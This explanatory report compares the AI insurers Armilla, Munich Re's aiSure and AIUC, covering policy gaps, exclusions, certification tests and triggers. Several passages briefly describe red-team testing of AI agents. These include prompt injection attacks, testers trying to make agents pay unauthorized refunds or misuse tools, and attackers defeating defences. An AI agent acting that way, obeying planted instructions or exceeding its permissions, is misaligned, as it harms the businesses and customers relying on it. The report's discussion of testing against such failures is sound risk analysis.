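# Armilla AI compared with Munich Re aiSure, AIUC and other insurers of AI failures

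## The gap in ordinary business insurance and the three firms compared

AI insurance covers losses that an AI system causes through its mistakes, such as giving a customer a false answer, missing a fraud or making a biased hiring decision. The few companies that sell it often test an AI system before agreeing to cover it, because insurers have little history of such losses to base prices on. Their customers are businesses that build AI products and want to reassure buyers, and businesses that use AI and worry about the consequences.

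Three of the sellers take very different approaches. Armilla AI, a Toronto company, assesses AI systems and sells liability insurance, which pays for legal defence and damages when a third party makes a claim. Investors at the Lloyd's of London insurance market carry the risk. Munich Re, the German reinsurance group, sells a family of policies called aiSure, best known for backing promises that an AI system will meet a stated performance measure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), of San Francisco, certifies and insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Most of the public evidence about all three comes from the companies themselves, and much of the rest comes from brokers and law firms that have their own services to sell.

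### One wrong answer and three ordinary policies

One much-cited AI failure involved very little money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within days, and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

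No airline would make an insurance claim over C$812. But if 10,000 customers had received the same answer and each had lost as much as Moffatt, the airline would owe about C$6.5 million before interest and fees, and it would check whether its insurance covered the bill. The tribunal had no reason to discuss insurance, and the outcome would depend on the exact wording of the policies, but the main arguments are easy to predict.

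Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. These customers lost only money, so the general liability insurer would probably refuse to pay even if AI had not been involved.

A cyber policy typically pays after an intrusion or a data breach, and nobody broke into Air Canada's chatbot. It would be harder to say whether the policy applied if an attacker had planted instructions that made the chatbot give false terms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of public insurance documents, gives this as an example of contested wording, because it is unclear whether such an attack counts as unauthorized access to a computer system.

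Professional liability insurance, or errors and omissions (E&O) cover, looks more promising because it covers negligent mistakes, and the tribunal found negligence. But it applies only to the professional services described in the policy, and an insurer could argue that refund advice on an airline's website is not one of them. Technology E&O covers companies that supply technology, so it might protect the chatbot's vendor but not the airline.

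### Silent AI exposure

Insurers call this uncertainty silent AI exposure, the chance that an older policy must pay for an AI loss that its wording neither names nor excludes. A business may discover a gap only when it makes a claim, and an insurer may owe money for a risk that it never priced. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), a legal commentary, adds that much of this risk is concentrated in a handful of model developers. One faulty model could therefore cause correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once.

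More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study that AIUC produced with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities. Rosanes (2026) reported the figure in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. It deserves some caution because AIUC sells the alternative, affirmative AI cover, meaning insurance whose wording expressly includes AI losses. The market for such cover is still small, though, which makes it easier to believe that most of the exposure sits in conventional policies.

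Leung and colleagues tried to work out from public documents which AI failures insurance covers. They compared 55 kinds of AI failure with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and coded what the documents indicate about each pairing. Only 461 of the 1,430 pairings showed any position. Of those, 52.7% were claims of cover, 27.5% were silent or unclear, and 19.7% were exclusions. The researchers treat the 52.7% as an upper bound because they counted a product page that mentions "hallucination" (a false output that the system presents as fact) as a claim of cover, regardless of what the contract provides.

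Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks, which ordinary property and liability policies once did not mention. In 2017, NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware, spread through company networks around the world and left insurers facing cyber losses under those policies. Lloyd's issued bulletins requiring its insurers to expressly include or exclude cyber losses. According to Leung and colleagues, the requirement applied to all property treaty business, the reinsurance of whole property portfolios, by 2020. A separate cyber insurance market grew alongside the exclusions.

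AI is a harder case than silent cyber, where the usual question is whether a cyber event is part of some other loss. Leung and colleagues argue that with AI, the parties may also disagree about whether the system caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was just part of the background.

### The exclusions

Many insurers have responded by adding AI exclusions to their ordinary policies, which are clauses that remove cover for losses arising from AI. The most influential exclusions in the United States come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most general liability insurers build on. Three ISO endorsements, or policy amendments, took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had already written a broader exclusion.

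| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI; the rest of the cover stays |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability (harm from goods after sale or work after completion) | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
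| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors and officers, E&O, and fiduciary liability | Claims over any use, deployment or development of AI |

Each of the three Verisk forms is optional for insurers, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for independent insurance agents.

The reach of these exclusions depends largely on the words "arising out of". Courts read that phrase broadly, so a claim with only a tangential link to generative AI could be excluded, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). A researcher at the insurance seller Trades Coverage said in Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) that an insurer could invoke the exclusion even if a contractor used AI only for a single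 estimate, if that estimate contributed to a later claim.

The definition of generative AI is also broad. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the one-page text of CG 35 08, applies it to any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains why insurers are nervous with the example of a camera system that inspects goods on a production line, passes an entire defective run, and turns one bad unit into thousands of claims. Few engineers would call that system generative, but an insurer could try to argue that "pass" is a response under the definition.

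The Verisk forms would change little for Air Canada, since general liability insurance would probably not have paid for the customers' financial losses anyway. The forms might not even apply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and one that followed a fixed script, with no training on data, would fall outside ISO's definition. The forms matter more for defamation claims. Rosanes reported that Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, has sued Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in its AI search summaries. A business that faced such a claim with CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 on its policy could probably not count on its general liability insurer.

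Berkley's form would worry the airline more, because it applies to E&O policies. The National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", which is not limited to generative AI. The exclusion also applies to a company's failure to notice AI-made content from someone else, and to its own AI policies and procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Leung and colleagues judged that it excludes 39 of their 55 kinds of failure. On a deliberately narrow reading, they found that the Verisk forms exclude only three, but they expect those forms to exclude more in practice.

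### Where the exclusions stood in late 2026

It is hard to establish how many policies carry these clauses. A Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The best available figure is a count of regulatory filings by Trades Coverage, which found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. The headline of Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) wrongly presents those records as policies. A filing lets an insurer use a form in a given state, but doesn't show how many customers, if any, have the clause. The same article reports that the large insurers Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents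 by April.

By autumn the trade press was reporting that more policies excluded AI. Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, described brokers urging businesses in October to check their cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through E&O policies as well as general liability. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that the market was split, with no clear standard, and that policies that didn't mention AI could still leave claims in dispute.

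Insurers also have reasons not to exclude AI broadly. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive, and that some insurers might prefer to charge for the risk. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". In a Gallagher survey cited by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses, but both can be true because many losses never become claims. As of July, McMullin knew of no leading court case on how to read the exclusions, so a buyer's cover depends on the wording of its latest renewal and on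 how courts would interpret it, which is still uncertain.

When ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. But Insurance Business reported in August 2026 that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, filled the gap that the AI exclusions leave. This difference helps explain why specialist sellers see an opening. Much of the affirmative AI cover on offer comes from specialist agencies that rely on Lloyd's.

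### Who sells the policy and who pays the claim

The company that markets an AI policy may not be the one that pays claims. A managing general agent (MGA) designs, prices and sells policies, while insurers carry the losses. It earns mainly commission, which gives those insurers a reason to watch which risks it accepts. A Lloyd's coverholder has a contract, called a binder, that authorizes it to issue policies on behalf of syndicates, the groups of investors who carry risk at Lloyd's. An insurer owes the policyholder money when a claim is valid. A reinsurer takes on part of an insurer's losses in return for part of the premium, and normally has no contract with the business that bought the original policy.

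Armilla is both an MGA and a coverholder. Lloyd's underwriters back its liability policy, and Chaucer, a specialty insurer owned by the reinsurance group China Re, says it leads the binder. Leung and colleagues class AIUC as an MGA too. Munich Re is chiefly a reinsurer, but it also owns companies that insure businesses directly, so it can back an AI policy entirely with its own capital.

### The three firms

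Armilla began in 2020 as an AI assurance company, testing, auditing or certifying systems so that people other than their makers could rely on them. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* still described it as a startup that assesses AI models when it moved into liability cover. In 2023 it joined the Lloyd's Lab, the market's programme for young companies. There, according to the Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI*, it designed a product warranty and a liability policy, and secured further capacity, the amount of loss that insurers agree to carry. The warranty came first, with Chaucer as its partner. Insurance Journal's *Chaucer Launches Standalone TPL Cover for AI Underperformance* (2025) reported that Chaucer also sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder, and FF News dates the approval to 2024. Armilla (2025) announced the liability policy on April 30, 2025, and its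 chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, presented it as an answer to "silent AI cover".

Munich Re's involvement goes back to a deal with Fraugster, a German-Israeli startup that sold an algorithm for detecting fraud in online payments. Fraugster bore its clients' costs when the algorithm let a fraudulent payment through. Munich Re examined the statistical models, their accuracy on unfamiliar data and the quality of Fraugster's staff, and its subsidiary Great Lakes Insurance SE then insured the startup against the cost of missed fraud. *Munich Re backs InsurTech start-up on AI-driven online sales security* (Sheehan, 2018) reported the deal on April 23, 2018. The arrangement resembled a performance guarantee, which promises that an AI system will meet a stated measure and provides compensation if it does not. Munich Re has since widened its range. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes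 cover for any type of model, including generative AI, and for a company's own losses and lawsuits as well as its guarantees to customers.

AIUC launched publicly on July 23, 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic. His co-founders are Brandon Wang, who had started a consumer underwriting business, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They proposed to combine three things that other companies often sell separately: a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1; independent audits against it; and insurance with better terms for products that pass. Kvist compares the standard to SOC 2, the security certificate that software startups show to corporate buyers. He also predicted a $500 billion market for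 AI agent insurance by 2030, though a founder's forecast for his own market should be treated with caution.

### Competing claims to be first

Each of these businesses has some claim to being first at something different. Munich Re's claim is the oldest, as it dates its first AI policy to 2018. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, agreed that it was first to market with insurance behind AI providers' performance guarantees. The article is trade journalism, but it comes from someone other than the seller.

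Lloyd's and FF News both describe Armilla as the first Lloyd's coverholder devoted solely to AI liability. That claim is about a type of company, so it is consistent with Munich Re having issued policies earlier. Armilla's *Launching with Lloyd's* (2025) made the broader claim that the company was the world's only MGA focused exclusively on AI insurance. Even if that was true in April 2025, it soon went out of date, because AIUC launched that July and Testudo, another specialist MGA, began underwriting in January 2026.

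On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), an AIUC customer that makes AI voices, announced a "first-of-its-kind" policy. It claimed to be the first company to go live with a policy backed by AIUC-1 and covering AI voice agents. ElevenLabs also wrote that its agents could now be insured "for the first time". That may well be true of its own agents, but it would be wrong about AI insurance in general, since Armilla had by then been selling cover for false AI outputs for nine months and Munich Re had been insuring AI models for nearly eight years.

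## How each insurer tests an AI system before covering it

Armilla, Munich Re and AIUC have little loss history to guide them, so they rely on tests of the AI system. Munich Re mainly wants an error rate that it can price. AIUC wants evidence that a company has certain safeguards and that they hold up under attack. Armilla wants to know how likely a system is to fail, and it draws on the systems it has tested before.

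### Armilla's evaluations

*Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler) reports that Armilla believes it can price policies without years of claims data. "We can project out the probability of that model failing," said Ramakrishnan, its chief executive. Ramakrishnan said Armilla's past tests show how this probability varies by industry and use, and what losses might follow. An applicant would therefore have to give Armilla access to the system and explain how the business uses it.

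According to Armilla AI (2026), each policy includes a certification of the AI system and a risk report, informed by more than 500 evaluations. Armilla calls the certification independent but does not name an outside assessor in its announcement. The announcement also gives no pass mark or example of how a better result changes the premium.

Ramakrishnan's claim is plausible for part of the problem. Suppose Armilla tests a hiring tool and finds that it ranks women below equally qualified men in 2% of comparisons. To price a liability policy, Armilla also needs to know how many people will apply for jobs, how many of those affected will find out and sue, and what each case will cost. Testing helps estimate the 2%, but the other numbers have to come from experience with discrimination lawsuits. Insurers have that experience, though mostly from cases where a person made the decision.

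Armilla lists seven priority sectors, from healthcare to customer support. If it had spread its 500 evaluations evenly among them, it would have only about 70 for each, and far fewer for any one use within a sector.

### Munich Re's technical review

Munich Re describes a two-step review. It first examines how the applicant built and maintains the model, looking for weaknesses such as training data that doesn't resemble real cases. It then uses records of the model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform in future. The applicant therefore has to provide those records and an account of its development process.

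An average error rate is not enough to assess an AI system for insurance. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Prosiegel, one of Munich Re's AI underwriters, also lists stress tests and checks of how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. A fraud detector might miss 1% of fraud overall but 10% of fraud on foreign cards, which would matter to a client about to expand abroad.

The client and Munich Re also need to agree on what counts as a failure. For a fraud detector, it could be a fraudulent payment that gets through. For a car maker that uses AI for final inspections, it could be an error rate above an agreed threshold. The definition needs care because a useless detector that blocked every payment would score perfectly if the guarantee counted only missed fraud.

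Munich Re says that a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. Stability matters because, as Prosiegel explains, the insurer covers errors above the expected level. A model with a steady 3% error rate could be cheaper to insure against exceeding 4% than one that averages 2% but sometimes jumps to 6%.

### How much a test can establish

The following calculation is an illustration and not Munich Re's method. A model makes 80 errors in 10,000 test cases, and its seller wants to guarantee an error rate below 1%. The test result is comfortably below that, but the model may have been lucky with the cases it got. The chance that its true error rate is above 1% can be estimated in four steps:

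1. The observed error rate is 80 / 10,000 = 0.8%.
2. The standard error, which measures how far such a result typically strays from the true rate, is √(0.008 × 0.992 / 10,000), or about 0.09 percentage points.
3. The guarantee is 0.2 percentage points above the observed rate, which is about 2.2 standard errors.
4. On a normal curve, about 1.2% of the area lies beyond that distance, so the chance is about 1.2%.

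If the model instead makes 8 errors in 1,000 cases, the observed rate is still 0.8%, but the standard error grows to 0.28 percentage points. The guarantee is then only 0.7 standard errors from the observed rate, and the chance rises to about 24%. An insurer that saw only the 0.8% rate would miss this difference.

The normal curve is a rough approximation when errors are this rare. An exact calculation that initially treats every error rate as equally likely gives about 2% and 33%. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.8% would break the guarantee about 28% of the time if the guarantee covered only 1,000 live cases, because it would make ten or more errors that often.

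All these figures depend on future cases resembling the test cases, and often they won't. Prosiegel distinguishes two ways they can differ. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes. If the model gets 0.5% of easy cases and 2% of hard ones wrong, and 20% of the test cases were hard, its overall error rate is the 0.8% above. If the share of hard cases rises to 40%, the error rate becomes 1.1% and the seller breaks the guarantee, even though the model hasn't changed. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, for instance because fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers.

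More test cases would reduce the sampling error but not drift. A model update can be worse, since the test results then apply to a model the client no longer uses. So it makes sense for Munich Re to ask how a client monitors and updates its model as well as how well the model scored.

AI agents can change in even more ways. AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The company recommended that banks reassess an agent after material changes to its model, instructions, data sources, tools or permissions. It added that testing the underlying model alone can't show whether a bank has the finished agent under control.

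### AIUC-1 and its audits

AIUC-1 covers failures that would be hard to express as a single error rate. *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's* (Stan, 2026) put the number of requirements at 51 in August. They fall into six domains. The examples below come partly from CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

| Domain | Examples of what it addresses |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of confidential or personal data |
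| Security | Unauthorized access, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads |
| Safety | Harmful or biased replies to customers |
| Reliability | False answers, and unauthorized use of software tools |
| Accountability | Records of the agent's actions, and notices telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| Society | Use of the agent for cyberattacks or to cause a catastrophe |

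AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorized refund. The applicant shows that the agent can use only approved tools and has transaction limits, and that the company records each tool call. The company may also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent break these rules.

AIUC's founders explained the wider process in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. Before signing a contract, AIUC compares the applicant's safeguards with the standard, row by row, and estimates the work needed to close the gaps. It can then help the applicant close them. The host suggested a price in the five or six figures, and Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said that was broadly correct. Schellman, an audit firm, says most organizations need about four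 to eight weeks.

AIUC works with outside auditors. Schellman collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI, the British standards body, also audits operational controls for AIUC-1. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of prompts designed to make it fail.

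AIUC bases its tests partly on real incidents, and Kvist gave Air Canada's invented refund policy as an example. In the first round, agents sometimes fail up to 25% of certain kinds of attack. After the company adds safeguards, Kvist said, the failure rate often drops by 90%, which would turn 25% into 2.5%. The drop may partly reflect defences built against attacks AIUC had already tried. The host raised this problem, citing research in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that testing had no neat stopping point and that the decision depended on how much assurance customers would pay for.

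The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests each quarter. It doesn't guarantee a particular failure rate. Kvist said much of the standard concerns disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer may accept different risks. A buyer therefore has to read the report to learn how the agent performed. His co-founder, Dattani, said insurers can use the same results for pricing by estimating what each failure would have cost in the real world. He also said unmet requirements would affect the premium, but gave no figures.

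### Lovable's certification

Lovable's product lets people build software by chatting with an AI. On July 22, 2026, Lovable (2026) announced that it was the first coding agent platform to earn the AIUC-1 certificate. Coding agents raise problems that customer service chatbots don't, because the code they write may handle personal data long after the conversation ends. Stan reported that 80% of the people who build with Lovable are non-technical, so many of them would struggle to spot a security flaw.

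AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. By July, according to Lovable's announcement, it covered several matters especially relevant to coding agents: the handling of secrets such as passwords, secure defaults for generated code, and sandboxed execution (running code where it can't damage other systems). Gustafsson, writing for Lovable, said that the process covered 75 agent risks and that an accredited auditor reviewed all 51 requirements. Lovable must pass new tests every quarter to keep the certificate.

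It is less clear whether the certificate comes with insurance. Stan wrote that customers using a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's, and that certification and liability "arrive together". But Lovable's announcement doesn't mention insurance, and the AIUC founders described certification and insurance as separate purchases that often appeal to the same companies. A Lovable customer should therefore ask to see a policy before assuming one exists.

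The customer should also ask exactly what AIUC tested. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to include. Zeltser also recommends checking the model versions and asking for the latest quarterly results. This seems particularly sensible for a coding platform, which may switch models between tests.

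### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to companies that pass. It also accredits the auditors, and each vendor chooses which one to hire. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings. If AIUC becomes known as strict, some vendors may look for an easier certificate elsewhere.

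AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest. Rating agencies lost little directly when their ratings proved wrong, but Dattani said AIUC's pay would depend on insurers' profit on its policies, and Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses. The founders also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products and whose mark still appears on light bulbs.

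This answer is good for agents that AIUC insures but weaker for agents that it only certifies. AIUC collects the certification fee within the year, whether or not the client buys a policy, while a lawsuit over a badly tested agent may take years. If most clients want only the certificate, AIUC will have much the same incentives as a rating agency. It would therefore be very useful for AIUC to publish the share of certified agents that it also insures.

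Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that AIUC had partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. If the AICPA eventually accredits the auditors, that outside oversight would answer part of Zeltser's criticism, though AIUC would still run the tests and sell the insurance.

Armilla has a similar conflict if it issues its own certifications, because it also earns money from the policies that go with them. Munich Re has less of a conflict because it tests a model mainly to decide whether to risk its own money, so it would be the first to lose money if the test were too lenient.

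### Whether better results mean smaller losses

None of the three firms has a public claims record showing that systems with better test results cause smaller losses. Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018 and may have useful private data, but outsiders can't check it. Ramakrishnan and the AIUC founders argue that test results can substitute for claims data. Dattani called the results of adversarial testing "a massive pool of synthetic data" for insurers.

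In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) calls the complaint about missing data distracting, since every new risk starts without a loss history. Trout works at AIUC but completed the research before joining. His best example is nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

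This shows that insurers can sometimes judge the overall size of a new risk, but not that they can tell a safe reactor from a dangerous one. Armilla and AIUC have taken on the equivalent of that harder task for AI systems. Comparing certified agents with uncertified ones wouldn't show whether they can do it, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification. It would be more convincing if, among certified agents doing similar work, those with fewer test failures also had fewer claims.

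### Whether insurance makes AI safer

AIUC argues that insurance can reduce harm as well as pay for it. Companies want lower premiums, so they adopt safeguards, and insurers want fewer claims, so they pay for better standards and audits. AIUC's founders trace the idea to the fire insurance company Benjamin Franklin started in Philadelphia in 1752, which set rules for buildings and inspected them. Trout adds that car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags, and that deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Roads, medicine and the law also changed over that century, so insurers were responsible for only part of the decline.

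Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. For years, cyber insurers relied on long annual questionnaires in which companies described their own security. Trout notes that cyber insurance became profitable even though insurers struggled to price individual risks, because a company's size and sector predict losses well enough across a whole portfolio. But a premium based only on size and sector gives a company no reason to improve its security.

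More recently, cyber insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. That suggests AIUC-1 might do more good as a condition of cover than as a way to earn a discount. But multi-factor authentication is well understood and fairly simple. Kvist admits that AI security has no equivalent cure-all, so AIUC will find it harder to decide what to require.

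Trout was responding to the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. He concedes that after a cyberattack, some insurers have provided lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This may reduce what the insurer pays in court, but it may also leave the client knowing less about how to prevent the next attack. AI insurers could be tempted to do the same after an agent fails. Trout proposes legislation that forces companies to disclose incidents and clarifies who is liable, which would give insurers less to gain from keeping the findings quiet.

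## What makes each policy pay, and for which losses

Testing helps an insurer estimate how often an AI system will fail, but the contract determines which failures lead to a payment. Each policy has a trigger, which is the event or measurement required before the insurer pays. The trigger for a performance guarantee is usually a measurement showing that the system did worse than its seller promised. For liability insurance, it is usually a claim by someone outside the company. A system can fall short of its guarantee without anyone suing, and one that meets its guarantee can still cause a lawsuit.

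The insurers keep most of their contracts private, and a signed contract may differ from what they advertise. The most detailed public document is a sample term sheet for Armilla's warranty.

| Product | Who buys it | Who receives the money | Trigger | Known exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure for vendors | Companies that sell AI | The vendor, which compensates its clients | The AI misses its guaranteed performance | No public list |
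| aiSure for users (aiSelf) | Companies that use their own AI or AI they have bought | The company itself | The AI underperforms on an agreed measure | No public list |
| Armilla's warranty | Now mainly AI vendors | The vendor's customer | The AI misses measures that Armilla has verified | In 2024: attacks, outages, misuse, changed models and others |
| Armilla's liability policy | Companies that build or use AI | Claimants and the insured company's lawyers | A claim or investigation over an AI failure, sometimes with a performance threshold | No public list |
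| AIUC's policy | Companies that sell AI agents | Claimants and the insured company's lawyers | A claim over harm that an agent caused | No public list |

### aiSure for sellers and users of AI

Munich Re designed the vendor form of aiSure to help vendors sell new AI products to wary buyers. The vendor guarantees its product's accuracy, which creates a liability on the vendor's balance sheet, according to Munich Re's *aiSure* page. Munich Re takes on that liability for a premium. If the AI misses the guaranteed figure, the vendor compensates its client and Munich Re covers the cost.

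The client doesn't have to prove negligence, because the vendor owes the money under its own promise. This makes aiSure useful for small, frequent errors. Few companies would sue over a fraud detector that missed one fraudulent $50 payment, but 20,000 of them would cost $1 million. Munich Re points out that an AI system keeps making the same mistake until someone corrects it.

The form for companies that use AI pays for their own losses, such as lost revenue after a bad decision. Munich Re's *aiSelf*, which describes this cover under a separate name, gives the example of a regional bank that wants to use AI models instead of people to value homes for its mortgages. Professional indemnity insurance had protected the bank against overvaluations, but the bank worries that the models may be inaccurate. Munich Re pays for the bank's losses if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not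 have made.

Suppose the AI values a house at $500,000 and the bank lends 80% of that, or $400,000. The borrower defaults before repaying anything and the house sells for $350,000, so the bank loses $50,000. If a human valuer would have valued the house at $420,000, the bank would have lent only $336,000 and recovered all of it. Munich Re would then owe the bank $50,000, minus any deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder bears). If a human would also have valued the house at $500,000 and house prices fell later, Munich Re would owe nothing.

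It could be hard to agree on what the human would have said, since valuers often disagree. The contract would need a method, such as asking three valuers to price the house from the information available on the day of the loan.

### Armilla's product warranty

Armilla's warranty originally covered much less than a customer's full losses. Under One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), the warranty insured the company that bought the AI model and would pay at most the model's annual cost. The premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription. For a hiring tool that cost $200,000 a year, the warranty would have cost $6,000 to $10,000, plus an assessment fee of $10,000 to $20,000. The customer could have recovered at most $200,000, even if bad hires had cost it far more.

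The warranty guaranteed that the model would meet the performance and fairness measures in Armilla's assessment. If it didn't, the customer had to notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem before asking Armilla for reimbursement.

The warranty did not cover outages, uses outside the model's intended purpose, or failures caused by a cyberattack or an adversarial attack (inputs designed to fool the model). It also excluded failures after the vendor changed the model in a way that affected its performance, and cases where the customer's data was missing, inaccurate or misleading compared with the data Armilla had evaluated. The data exclusion could matter a lot, because an insurer might try to treat ordinary drift as a problem with the customer's data.

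Later versions of Armilla's warranty look more generous. In November 2025, Armilla (2025) announced a warranty for MKIII, whose model helps credit unions decide whom to lend to. The warranty pays for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below thresholds that Armilla has verified. Armilla did not announce the thresholds or the limit. It now markets the warranty to AI vendors as "Armilla Guaranteed", which can also apply to measures of bias and to agreed business outcomes (Armilla, *AI Insurance*).

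This warranty is very similar to aiSure for vendors. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners explained its advantage over a typical E&O policy. The warranty pays if a chatbot operates outside its defined parameters and causes a financial loss, whereas under the E&O policy the customer would first have to sue the technology provider.

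### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla's liability policy pays when someone makes a claim against the insured company, but its first version also had a performance condition. In April 2025, Armilla described the trigger as an AI system's underperformance, such as a failure to perform as intended, or critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies that lead to damages. *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance* (Cueto, 2025) reported that the policy was for clients based in the United States but applied worldwide.

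The Financial Times, in an article that Armilla republished as *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), reported that a single mistake would not be enough for a payout, although that description suggests one hallucination would be. The insurer would have to judge that the AI had performed below initial expectations. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose information was correct 95% of the time at first and only 85% later, which means its error rate tripled from 5% to 15%. Ramakrishnan said that Armilla would assess the probability of degradation and then "compensate if the models degrade".

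Armilla also said that it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. A chatbot that had given the wrong bereavement rule since its first day might not have met that condition, because its performance might never have declined and its overall accuracy might have been excellent.

In January 2026, Armilla (2026) announced a wider policy with an "all risks" scope. In property insurance, this phrase usually means that the insurer covers every cause of loss that the contract doesn't exclude. Armilla listed six kinds of loss in particular:

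- financial losses that third parties suffer because of hallucinations, inaccuracies, drift or measurable underperformance
- claims over an AI's outputs, such as defamation or the disclosure of trade secrets
- claims over an agent's wrong decisions, misuse of tools or failure to escalate a problem
- claims and investigations over private data that an AI reveals without a security breach
- damage to other people's property
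- legal costs and insurable fines from investigations under AI laws, such as the EU AI Act

Armilla also added traditional general liability coverage, which could help a company whose ordinary policy now excludes generative AI.

The first item on the list puts "or" between hallucinations and measurable underperformance, which suggests that a single false answer could now be enough. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* partly supports this reading. In one of its scenarios, a retailer's chatbot invents a refund policy, customers bring a class action, and the insurance pays for the settlement and agreed defence costs. The scenario involves no fall in accuracy. In another, however, the policy includes a "Model Metric" for a procurement agent's order accuracy, and the insurance pays after the agent falls below it. Some contracts may therefore still include a performance threshold,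 and Armilla says that cover depends on the issued wording.

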